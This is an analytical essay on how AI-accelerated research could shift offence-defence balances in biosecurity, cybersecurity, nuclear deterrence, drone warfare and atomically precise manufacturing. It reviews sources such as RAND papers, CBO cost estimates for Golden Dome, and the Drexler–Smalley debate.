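Even 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. If infections doubled every week, 1,000 cases would become about 20 million by the deadline. If other measures slowed the doubling to once every 30 days, there would be about 10,000. A society therefore needs ways to slow the spread until a vaccine arrives.

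### RAND's asymmetries and protection against any pathogen

The trouble with vaccines is part of a wider imbalance. In August 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND listed five asymmetries between biological attack and defence. By the account in Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four favour the attacker:

- Speed: pathogens spread by themselves, and countermeasures do not.
- Cost: an attack can cost far less than vaccines, stockpiles and standing response teams.
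- Choice of target: more than 1,500 pathogens are known to infect people, and an attacker needs only one, while defenders must prepare for all of them everywhere.
- Tolerance for failure: an attacker can fail and try again, but a single defensive failure could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defenders, who have more money and better laboratories and can openly use scientific research and work with one another, while attackers have to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads expertise.

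The list does not rank the asymmetries by importance, so the four-to-one count does not measure the size of the overall advantage. The fifth may have mattered a great deal until now, because an attack that is cheap in principle still requires people who can carry it out. The fourth is also less absolute than it sounds, because a second defence can still stop an outbreak that gets past the first, and a society that detects the outbreak early may contain it.

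Defences that work against unidentified pathogens reduce the attacker's advantage in choosing a target. A well-fitting respirator filters airborne particles whatever they carry. Ventilation, air filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light can reduce the amount of infectious material in indoor air even if no one has identified it.

These measures do not have to be perfect, because partial defences can together stop an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once defences block more than two-thirds of that transmission. Suppose masks halved transmission and cleaner air cut what remained by 40 percent. Each case would then lead to 0.9 new ones (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak would die out. These figures are invented, and many people might not wear the masks.

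Early detection makes the other defences more effective. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers to look for anything unusual that is spreading, including pathogens nobody has seen before. If infections double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier has one-sixteenth as many cases. AI is well suited to searching this sequence data. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026) called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

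Respirators and air filters also take years to manufacture and install, but the work can begin before anyone knows what the threat will be. Faster research can speed up a vaccine programme only once the pathogen is known. Respirators stockpiled this year would be just as useful if AI sped up the design of pathogens next year. This is good evidence that defence can keep up even if threats develop faster. It also means that protection depends more on spending that governments could begin now than on how capable their AI systems become.

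### Finding flaws in software and fixing them

Defenders should have a better chance against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, as Chan and colleagues expect. Programs can write and test a patch at computer speed, and a company can send it to millions of customers overnight.

AI has sped up the search for software flaws. Security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed.

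A larger count can be good news, because the flaws already existed and nobody can repair them until someone finds them. But if attackers still exploit 1.4 percent and the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Attackers may also exploit some of this year's other flaws later.

Large companies can use AI to fix security flaws as well as find them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

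The record is worse for software in general. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed. Maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports, but the figure gives an idea of the backlog.

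AI finds software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them because an AI company can run thousands of searches at once, while a person has to handle each report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to check that the flaw is real, repair it without breaking anything else and publish a new version. AI can draft the repair, but somebody who understands the program still has to accept responsibility for it. If a project's maintainers can handle ten reports a month and receive a hundred, the backlog grows by ninety a month, however good the reports are.

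A published software repair protects users only once they install it. A phone may do this overnight, but a hospital or power company may have to test the new version and schedule a shutdown first, and some old machines no longer receive updates. Attackers can also learn from the repair that the older version has a weakness, so anyone who delays may become less safe than before.

AI companies try to give defenders a head start. In November, Anthropic released one model in two versions, one with strong safeguards for everyone and a less restricted one for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* says the strongest case for excitement about defence is the argument for giving security professionals the best AI tools.

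Defenders' head start is short. Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity in October. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, including by removing their safeguards. Half a year is ample for a company that installs security updates every week, but a water utility that updates its control systems once a year could still be exposed when attackers obtain the same abilities.

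Anthropic saw no sign that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but attackers do not need them, because AI can exploit ordinary carelessness with less effort and in more places. In the long run, defenders might find and repair most of the serious flaws in widely used software. That would fit the models in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, in which rising investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. The present backlog of repairs suggests that the first stage is not over.

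### What security practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. The survey, conducted for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026, asked about both biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its specialised sections were optional.

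Of the 42 who answered on cybersecurity, 88 percent expected AI to improve defence significantly or transform it, but 57 percent expected the balance to shift towards attackers. These answers are compatible if both sides improve and attackers improve sooner. Seventy percent ranked attacks that move faster than defenders can respond among the top three challenges, and 68 percent included the lower skill an attack would need.

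The respondents' written answers suggest that small operators are the most exposed. One named water, rural power and municipal systems as the highest-risk targets. Another expected AI to widen the gap between rich companies and smaller ones while making crime cheaper. Others hoped AI would narrow the gap by doing basic security work for organisations that cannot afford specialists. The outcome may depend more on who pays to install and run AI than on what it can do.

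Of the 25 people who answered about biological and chemical weapons, 13 thought AI favoured attack, 3 thought it favoured defence, 6 expected a rough balance, and 3 were unsure. Some found AI-designed pathogens alarming in themselves, while others thought that producing and spreading a pathogen would remain much harder than designing it.

With so few respondents, a handful of different people could have changed these percentages considerably. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, supported the survey. The results are most useful for showing that practitioners who expect great benefits for defence can still expect attackers to gain first. When asked which single application would do most against biological and chemical threats, 36 percent chose disease surveillance and early warning, the most common answer, and 20 percent chose accelerated medical countermeasures,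 which include vaccines.

### How far the pattern extends

In both fields, AI has sped up design more than deployment. A vaccine designed in two days still needed most of a year of trials, and software flaws found by AI remain open until maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. This supports the claim that defences can lag even when defenders have AI as good as the attackers'. But deployment slows defenders more than attackers only because attacks in these fields spread by copying, and so need little deployment.

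Weapons that need factories give rivals time to respond, because a state that designed a better missile in an afternoon would still have to build it. Faster design may therefore frighten rivals without speeding up the attack as much. Small drones fall between pathogens and missiles, since each one is cheap but a large swarm still needs a supply chain. Machines that could copy themselves from common materials, if anyone built them, would resemble pathogens more than missiles.

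People's choices also affect the length of the delay. Automatic updates have cut it from months to hours for many phones and web browsers. Human immune systems can't be updated that quickly, but governments can install air filters and buy respirators before an outbreak, and they can pay maintainers to fix the backlog of software flaws. These measures would help even if the century of progress took the full hundred years.

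## Nuclear deterrence and drone swarms: whether rapid change makes war more likely

Even a purely defensive invention can make war more likely if it takes away a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and its rival builds a shield that stops 80 percent of incoming warheads. If the country launched all 300, 60 would get through, which would still be a catastrophe for the rival. But if the rival attacked first and destroyed 90 percent of the warheads before launch, the country could fire only 30, and 6 would get through. The shield therefore protects the rival best if the rival starts the war. Knowing this, the country might strike before the shield was ready, or order its forces to launch at the first sign of attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

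During the Cold War, each side usually had years to respond to the other's inventions by building more missiles or hiding them better. If research sped up, one side might get a new missile shield or sensor before the other could respond, since a missile submarine can take 11 years to build.

### How a country could lose its second strike

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list inventions that very advanced AI might produce. These include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, a shield against ballistic missiles, and elaborate deceptions that leave commanders unsure what is happening. The paper gives no estimate of how likely each one is.

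Submarines matter most, because nobody can reliably find them at sea. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the new Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Superconductors could be one way to improve sensing, because they make very sensitive magnetic detectors, but they need extreme cold. AI is helping researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

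A submarine's magnetic field is hard to detect from far away. The field of a steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a sensor a thousand times as sensitive, which must also distinguish the hull from natural magnetic noise. Even if each sensor had a range of 10 kilometres, covering the world's oceans would take more than a million of them. A navy could watch a smaller patrol area with far fewer, but it would still have to build, place and maintain them.

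Launchers on trucks are easier to see but can move. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. An attacker would have to track the truck until shortly before impact and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

An attacker could also target the command system, the people and communications links that turn a leader's decision into a launch. A cyberattack might delay the launch order long enough for missiles to destroy the weapons. Governments can protect themselves by disconnecting the most important computers from outside networks, but some other precautions could start a war if they malfunctioned. For example, the Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand in the West, to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's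 leaders.

### The case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Fearon thinks a country with AGI could escape retaliation only with a strike almost certain to disarm its enemy or a near-perfect defence, and that it is unlikely to get either.

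A disarming strike has to destroy almost every target at once. Suppose a country has 4 submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 54 is only about one in three (0.98^54), and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. This calculation assumes that the attacker's success against one target doesn't affect its chances against the others. If one discovery exposed every submarine, they could all be lost together, but one software error could also make the whole attack fail.

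Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not be confident about how likely it was to work. Defenders can make the problem harder with decoys and random movements. They can also find ways around a missile shield. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

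Economic growth would not remove the danger of retaliation either. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win.

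Fearon's argument is strongest for countries with large and varied arsenals. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only one or two of them at sea, so it has much less margin for error. He makes a more convincing case that countermeasures exist than that they would arrive in time. He acknowledges that AI could weaken existing forces, and that the arms race to restore them could be dangerous. He considers a planned attack unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He is most concerned that AI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

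### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a national missile shield. President Donald Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome on 27 January 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The programme's most ambitious component is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Trump wanted the shield operational by 2028.

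The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (October 2026) described two aims for the American missile shield: defending against an attack meant to kill the country's leaders and against attacks by rogue states. Protecting leaders could make deterrence more stable, because it preserves their ability to order retaliation. But other governments may not believe that the shield will stay limited, since the same interceptors could protect the United States from retaliation after an American first strike.

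Trump originally put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent estimates for Congress, put it at $1.19 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's version includes 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only 10 targets at once. So many are needed because they circle the Earth, and at any moment most are too far from the launch site to help.

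According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), the space layer would cost about $730 billion. That is $73 billion for each missile it could stop at once. A new long-range missile costs roughly $200 million, so an attacker could add missiles for less than a three-hundredth of the cost of the interceptors needed to stop them. Russia already has hundreds of long-range missiles, many of which carry several warheads.

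The CBO based its estimate on an illustrative design because the administration had not published enough detail. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that outside estimators simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he has conceded that the space interceptors may be too expensive to build.

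Golden Dome's immediate problem is money. Congress provided about $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon wants $17 billion more through a second special budget bill, according to *CBO Tells Merkley*, from the office of Senator Jeff Merkley, who opposes the programme. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported that the programme had already committed 90 percent of its funding by August. Guetlein warned that the programme would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

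The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego reject the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). In the Atlantic Council's *Forward Defense in-depth analysis* series, Henry Obering, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's missile defence agency, argues that better technology and political will have made a national shield more feasible than ever. Also in the series, the nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda argues that a shield would risk prompting adversaries to build more weapons. They could do so freely because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

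On the CBO's figures, Golden Dome would leave Russia able to retaliate. It could still start an arms race, because Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for what the shield might become in twenty years.

### Striking before the gap opens

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's weapons, so a feared breakthrough can be as dangerous as a real one. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller identifies preventive attack as the most likely path from an AI race to war. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still had a chance.

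A rough formula shows when this could seem worthwhile. Let p be the chance, in the leaders' judgement, that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, and L the loss they would then suffer. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and W the cost of the war. An attack looks better than waiting if

s × p × L > W

If L is 100, W is 40 and s is 0.6, leaders would attack only if they thought p was above two-thirds, even if their estimate was wrong. But if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, W might be close to 100. Once W reaches 60, leaders would not attack even if they were certain of the rival's breakthrough. A secure second strike therefore protects a country pulling ahead as well as one falling behind.

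The pace of progress affects p. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual gains in AI, which give a lagging country time to respond, with abrupt gains, which could quickly give the leader a decisive advantage. The lagging country has a strong reason to attack only if the gains are abrupt.

History gives some reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Governments have been more willing to attack countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons: Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear programme.

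Researchers disagree about whether a faster AI race would reduce the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities, and that a quicker and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

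Kreps's argument is strongest if AGI arrives as one recognisable event, after which the strategic situation is clear to everyone. If AI then produced a stream of new sensors and weapons, each would bring its own period of ambiguity. The five RAND papers reach no joint conclusion on speed, though they broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. States would have a reason to intervene because a rival with a vastly superior AI could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it lost control.

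The threats would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or degrade its training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre or the power station. At the most extreme, it could attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because large data centres are vulnerable. Missiles can reach those above ground, and one built underground would take three to five times as long to construct. They recommend keeping data centres away from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves ordinary customers. They hope the standoff would allow time to agree on better safeguards.

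States would struggle to know when to act against a rival's AI project, because nothing as recognisable as a nuclear explosion marks the point at which it becomes dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that a rival might be unable to see important advances made inside a small data centre. If much of the progress came from better algorithms, counting chips from a satellite would miss it. States could wait for proof until it was too late, or attack a harmless project on suspicion.

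Sabotage might also only delay the developers, who would still know how they had built the system and might have copies elsewhere. The attacker would have to keep repeating the sabotage, risking escalation each time. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody ever carries out the threat, whereas MAIM may require states to carry it out whenever a rival tests the limit.

In his analysis of preventive attacks, Mueller also argues that secret cyberattacks and sabotage can be cheap, so a government may try them even if they will probably fail. The victim may be unable to prove who was responsible, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, in which case it would have little reason to sabotage the American effort.

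MAIM could restrain a government that has one enormous, visible project if a rival has good intelligence about it. It would be less reliable if many companies were advancing at once, because a rival would have to decide which of them to attack and how far to let each one go.

### What larger industries would do to arsenals

An industrial explosion would let states build far more weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Arsenals many times larger would make such a winter much more likely.

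However, industrial capacity does not determine how many warheads states build. The world had about 70,000 in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, even though its economy has more than doubled. Extra factories would matter most if an arms race had already begun, because states could then build many more weapons before the cost became unbearable.

Larger arsenals would be harder to destroy in a first strike, so they could strengthen deterrence, but they would also make war worse if deterrence failed. The greatest strain might come if one country's industry grew first. If output doubled every 20 months in two equal countries, a one-year head start would give the leader an economy about 1.5 times as large. That would be a major shift in conventional power, but overcoming a cost disadvantage of more than 300 to 1 in missile defence would take a head start of almost 14 years. A much cheaper way of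 stopping missiles would change this calculation, so new inventions threaten deterrence more than extra factories do.

### Drone swarms

Drones could become a weapon of mass destruction if a state or group built enough of them that could choose targets without human pilots. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so an attacker might build them quickly and in secret.

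The volume is roughly right, although the calculation puts the space for each drone, 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, at 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. About 8.2 billion such spaces would take up 262,000 cubic metres, and the example hangar holds about 260,000, so the drones would fill it completely.

Making and using the drones would be harder than storing them. The world's factories make about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to make 8.2 billion drones, and an industry that large would be hard to hide. The flying robot that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite as an example of what is already possible hovered for about 17 minutes, but drew its power through a wire. Weapons would have to carry their own energy, cope with wind and closed doors, and find their victims. A much smaller swarm could still kill a great many people, and an industrial explosion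 would make large swarms easier to build.

Cheap drones can be expensive to defend against. Russia has attacked Ukraine with long-range drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. In some months of 2025 Russia launched more than 5,000 such drones, and the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors all year. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones deep into Russia and used them to damage bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Cheap drones can therefore threaten part of a nuclear arsenal, which gives a government another reason to worry about a surprise attack.

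Defenders have adapted. Ukraine shoots down many drones with guns and with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, and it jams the signals of others. Fearon credits better drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but also with helping Ukraine halt Russian advances. He expects AI to favour defenders on land overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where drones can see them. Civilians benefit less from this, since a city cannot protect every resident with nets or jammers.

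A nuclear-armed country could still threaten to retaliate against a state that used a swarm for mass killing. Swarms would be more dangerous to people without nuclear protection, or if nobody could identify the attacker.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a binding treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for one by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

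Inspectors would also struggle to enforce an agreement limiting autonomous weapons, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into one that selects its own targets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the RAND collection, suggest requiring military AI systems to have distinctive hardware or other marks that inspectors can check. This might work for the armed forces of countries that joined the agreement, but it would not stop someone from secretly converting civilian drones.

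## Atomically precise manufacturing: whether it is possible, and what it would change

Factory output limits how fast anyone could build billions of drones, as well as the supply of respirators, rockets and missile interceptors. Atomically precise manufacturing might loosen all these limits at once. A machine that built products from individual molecules could also build more machines like itself, so a few could become many. Nobody has made such a machine, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone can.

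### From small lathes to designed proteins

The idea goes back to a December 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) imagined an operator controlling mechanical hands a quarter of normal size. These would make hands and tools a quarter of their own size, and so on downwards. If each set of hands made ten copies, the machines would multiply as they shrank. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman saw nothing in physics that would stop people from eventually arranging individual atoms, provided the result was chemically stable. He added that the method would be useless by then, because chemists would probably have learned to make any molecule in the usual way.

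K. Eric Drexler proposed building tiny machines from molecules instead of shrinking large ones. In *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), he pointed out that living cells are already full of molecular machines. The ribosome, for example, reads a strand of genetic code and joins amino acids in the order the code specifies, which proves that a molecular machine can build to instructions. But it makes only chains of amino acids, which then fold into proteins, and it works in water.

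Drexler wanted to design new proteins that would fold into machine parts. Machines made from these parts would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials by positioning reactive molecules. The second-generation machines could work without water.

In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that engineers had an easier task, because they could choose proteins that folded predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 were predictable, engineers would still have 10^600 to choose from.

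Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology differs from atomically precise manufacturing. Carbon nanotubes and the fine particles in sunscreen are nanomaterials, which manufacturers produce in bulk by fairly conventional processes. These processes control the average size and shape of the particles but not the position of every atom, and the particles do not build anything.

### How a machine would place a molecule

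*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) gives Drexler's picture of a single building step. A tool carries a reactive carbon group at its tip. The machine presses the group against a chosen spot until a new bond forms, then twists the tool by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds between the carbon and the tip. Pulling the tool away breaks the other bond and leaves the carbon behind.

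In a flask, molecules collide at random and react wherever they are most reactive. Drexler's machine would select the reaction site by its position, so it could change only one of two chemically identical sites.

Heat makes this difficult, because every part of the machine vibrates. A stiffer arm vibrates less. The chance that the tip strays far enough to hit the wrong site is roughly

chance of error ≈ e^(−K × d² ÷ 2E)

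Here K is the stiffness of the arm, d is how far the tip must stray to cause a mistake, and E is the thermal energy, about 4.14 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Suppose neighbouring sites are 0.25 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), so that d is 0.125 nanometres. The error rate then falls steeply as stiffness increases. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the arm would miss about six times in a billion. With twice the stiffness, it would miss about four times in 10^17.

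This is why Drexler's designs use short, thick arms made of materials like diamond. His book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, works through the physics and includes an arm of about four million atoms with a calculated error rate of 10^−15. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a simpler machine from *Nanosystems* that could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations. If each operation placed one atom, a cube a tenth of a micrometre wide, with about 10^8 atoms, would contain one mistake on average at an error rate of 10^−8, while at 10^−15 only one cube in ten million would contain any.

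The formula covers only errors in which the tip misses its target. A molecule in exactly the right place may still react in the wrong way, and radiation can damage finished parts.

### A kilogram an hour

A single arm placing one atom at a time would be hopelessly slow. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix notes that at a million atoms a second, it would take more than a billion years to make a gram of product.

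Drexler proposes using vast numbers of tiny arms. Smaller parts travel shorter distances, so they can repeat a movement more often. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, calculated that a tool 100 nanometres across could make its own mass in 100 seconds if it performed ten million operations a second. That rate is about ten times that of the fastest known enzymes, but the group thought even a hundredth of this productivity would be very worthwhile.

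*Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory that would make about a kilogram of product in about an hour. In the letters Baum printed, Drexler explains that the smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger ones would assemble those parts into bigger pieces. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, assembling a kilogram of carbon in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms. Arms of four million atoms each would together weigh about a gram, though the conveyors, computers and cooling equipment would weigh far more.

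Nobody could build 14 quadrillion arms individually, so the first machines would have to help build the rest. Going from one arm to 14 quadrillion takes about 54 doublings. That would take less than two months at one doubling a day, or four and a half years at one a month.

### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and campaigned for nanotechnology research, but he thought Drexler's machines were impossible. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that they would "never" arrive.

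He gave two reasons. The first was that a machine's fingers would be too fat. When an atom joins a surface, its bonds depend on all the atoms nearby, so he thought the machine would need a separate finger to control each one, and fingers made of atoms would not all fit in a reaction region about a nanometre wide. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky. An atom would cling to the finger that carried it and often fail to come off in the right place.

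Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move small molecules whose atoms were already bonded together, as enzymes do. Keeping a molecule from sticking to the tool would then be a matter of choosing a tool that held it firmly but released it when twisted or pulled.

Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work only in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He was wrong about water. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, points out in *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* that researchers had been publishing evidence to the contrary for almost two decades. In any case, Drexler's factories would use computers, conveyors and stiff mechanical tools, not enzymes.

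In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". This was a much better objection than his earlier one about fingers. Drexler had calculations showing that suitable reactions should exist, but hardly anyone had tried them, so the letters couldn't settle how many would work.

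"Never" already looked too strong that same year, when researchers in Osaka used only the mechanical force of a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. The experiment was a long way from a factory, but it did show a machine picking up an atom and letting it go.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), which grew out of a request from Congress, came close to being one. Its committee found that his arguments used accepted science but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It judged that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such factories could be calculated in theory but not reliably predicted.

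The tools did not exist either. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee therefore wanted experiments on the most important steps, and recommended funding researchers who could connect laboratory demonstrations to the long-term theory.

It compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and with studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published his analysis, but nobody has built a space elevator.

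### Progress in the laboratory

In 1981 Drexler wrote that anyone who denied his proposal would have to defend one of three claims: that people would never learn to design proteins, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines. Research since then has refuted one of these claims and found some evidence against another.

Researchers can now design proteins with AI programs, which propose sequences that fold into a specified shape. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein design, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that carry out a multi-step reaction. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that such tools have removed the obstacle that held up his proposed path to atomically precise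 manufacturing for forty years.

Machines made of designed proteins are much less advanced. In 2022 Baker's group described protein axles that turn inside protein rings, but they move by random thermal motion and aren't driven in a chosen direction. Other chemists have built small machines without proteins. One that David Leigh's group in Manchester reported in 2013 travelled along a molecular track and linked three amino acids in order. Each link took hours, whereas a bacterial ribosome can add about 20 amino acids a second.

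No protein machine has yet built parts for the stiffer machines that Drexler wants. Proteins are roughly as stiff as hard plastic, and diamond is several hundred times stiffer. If the arm in the earlier calculation were 300 times less stiff, its tip would typically wander by about 0.35 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring sites. Enzymes avoid this problem by enclosing molecules in close-fitting pockets, but each pocket suits only certain molecules. A general-purpose machine made of protein would be too floppy, which is one reason Drexler expects several generations of materials and devices before a factory becomes possible.

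Another approach uses a scanning probe microscope instead of proteins. The microscope moves an extremely sharp needle over a surface and can push, remove or deposit single atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in 35 xenon atoms, though such arrangements hold together only at very low temperatures. A later method makes sturdier structures by covering silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and using the needle to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. New atoms then attach only at the gaps.

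Australian researchers used this method to place phosphorus atoms in silicon, according to the National Research Council. By 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing had used it to make a small quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms. In 2025, a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, described using specially made molecules on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms off the tip of a probe. This is closer to Drexler's proposal, because the reaction happens where the machine brings the tip and the molecules together. But the molecules only removed atoms and did not build anything.

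These experiments are still very far from a factory. Researchers need a large set of reliable reactions that add atoms in three dimensions, and a way to replace worn or contaminated tips. They also need machines small enough to work in vast numbers, and a way for the first machines to build the next. No laboratory has publicly shown a machine that can build a working copy of its own arm from molecules.

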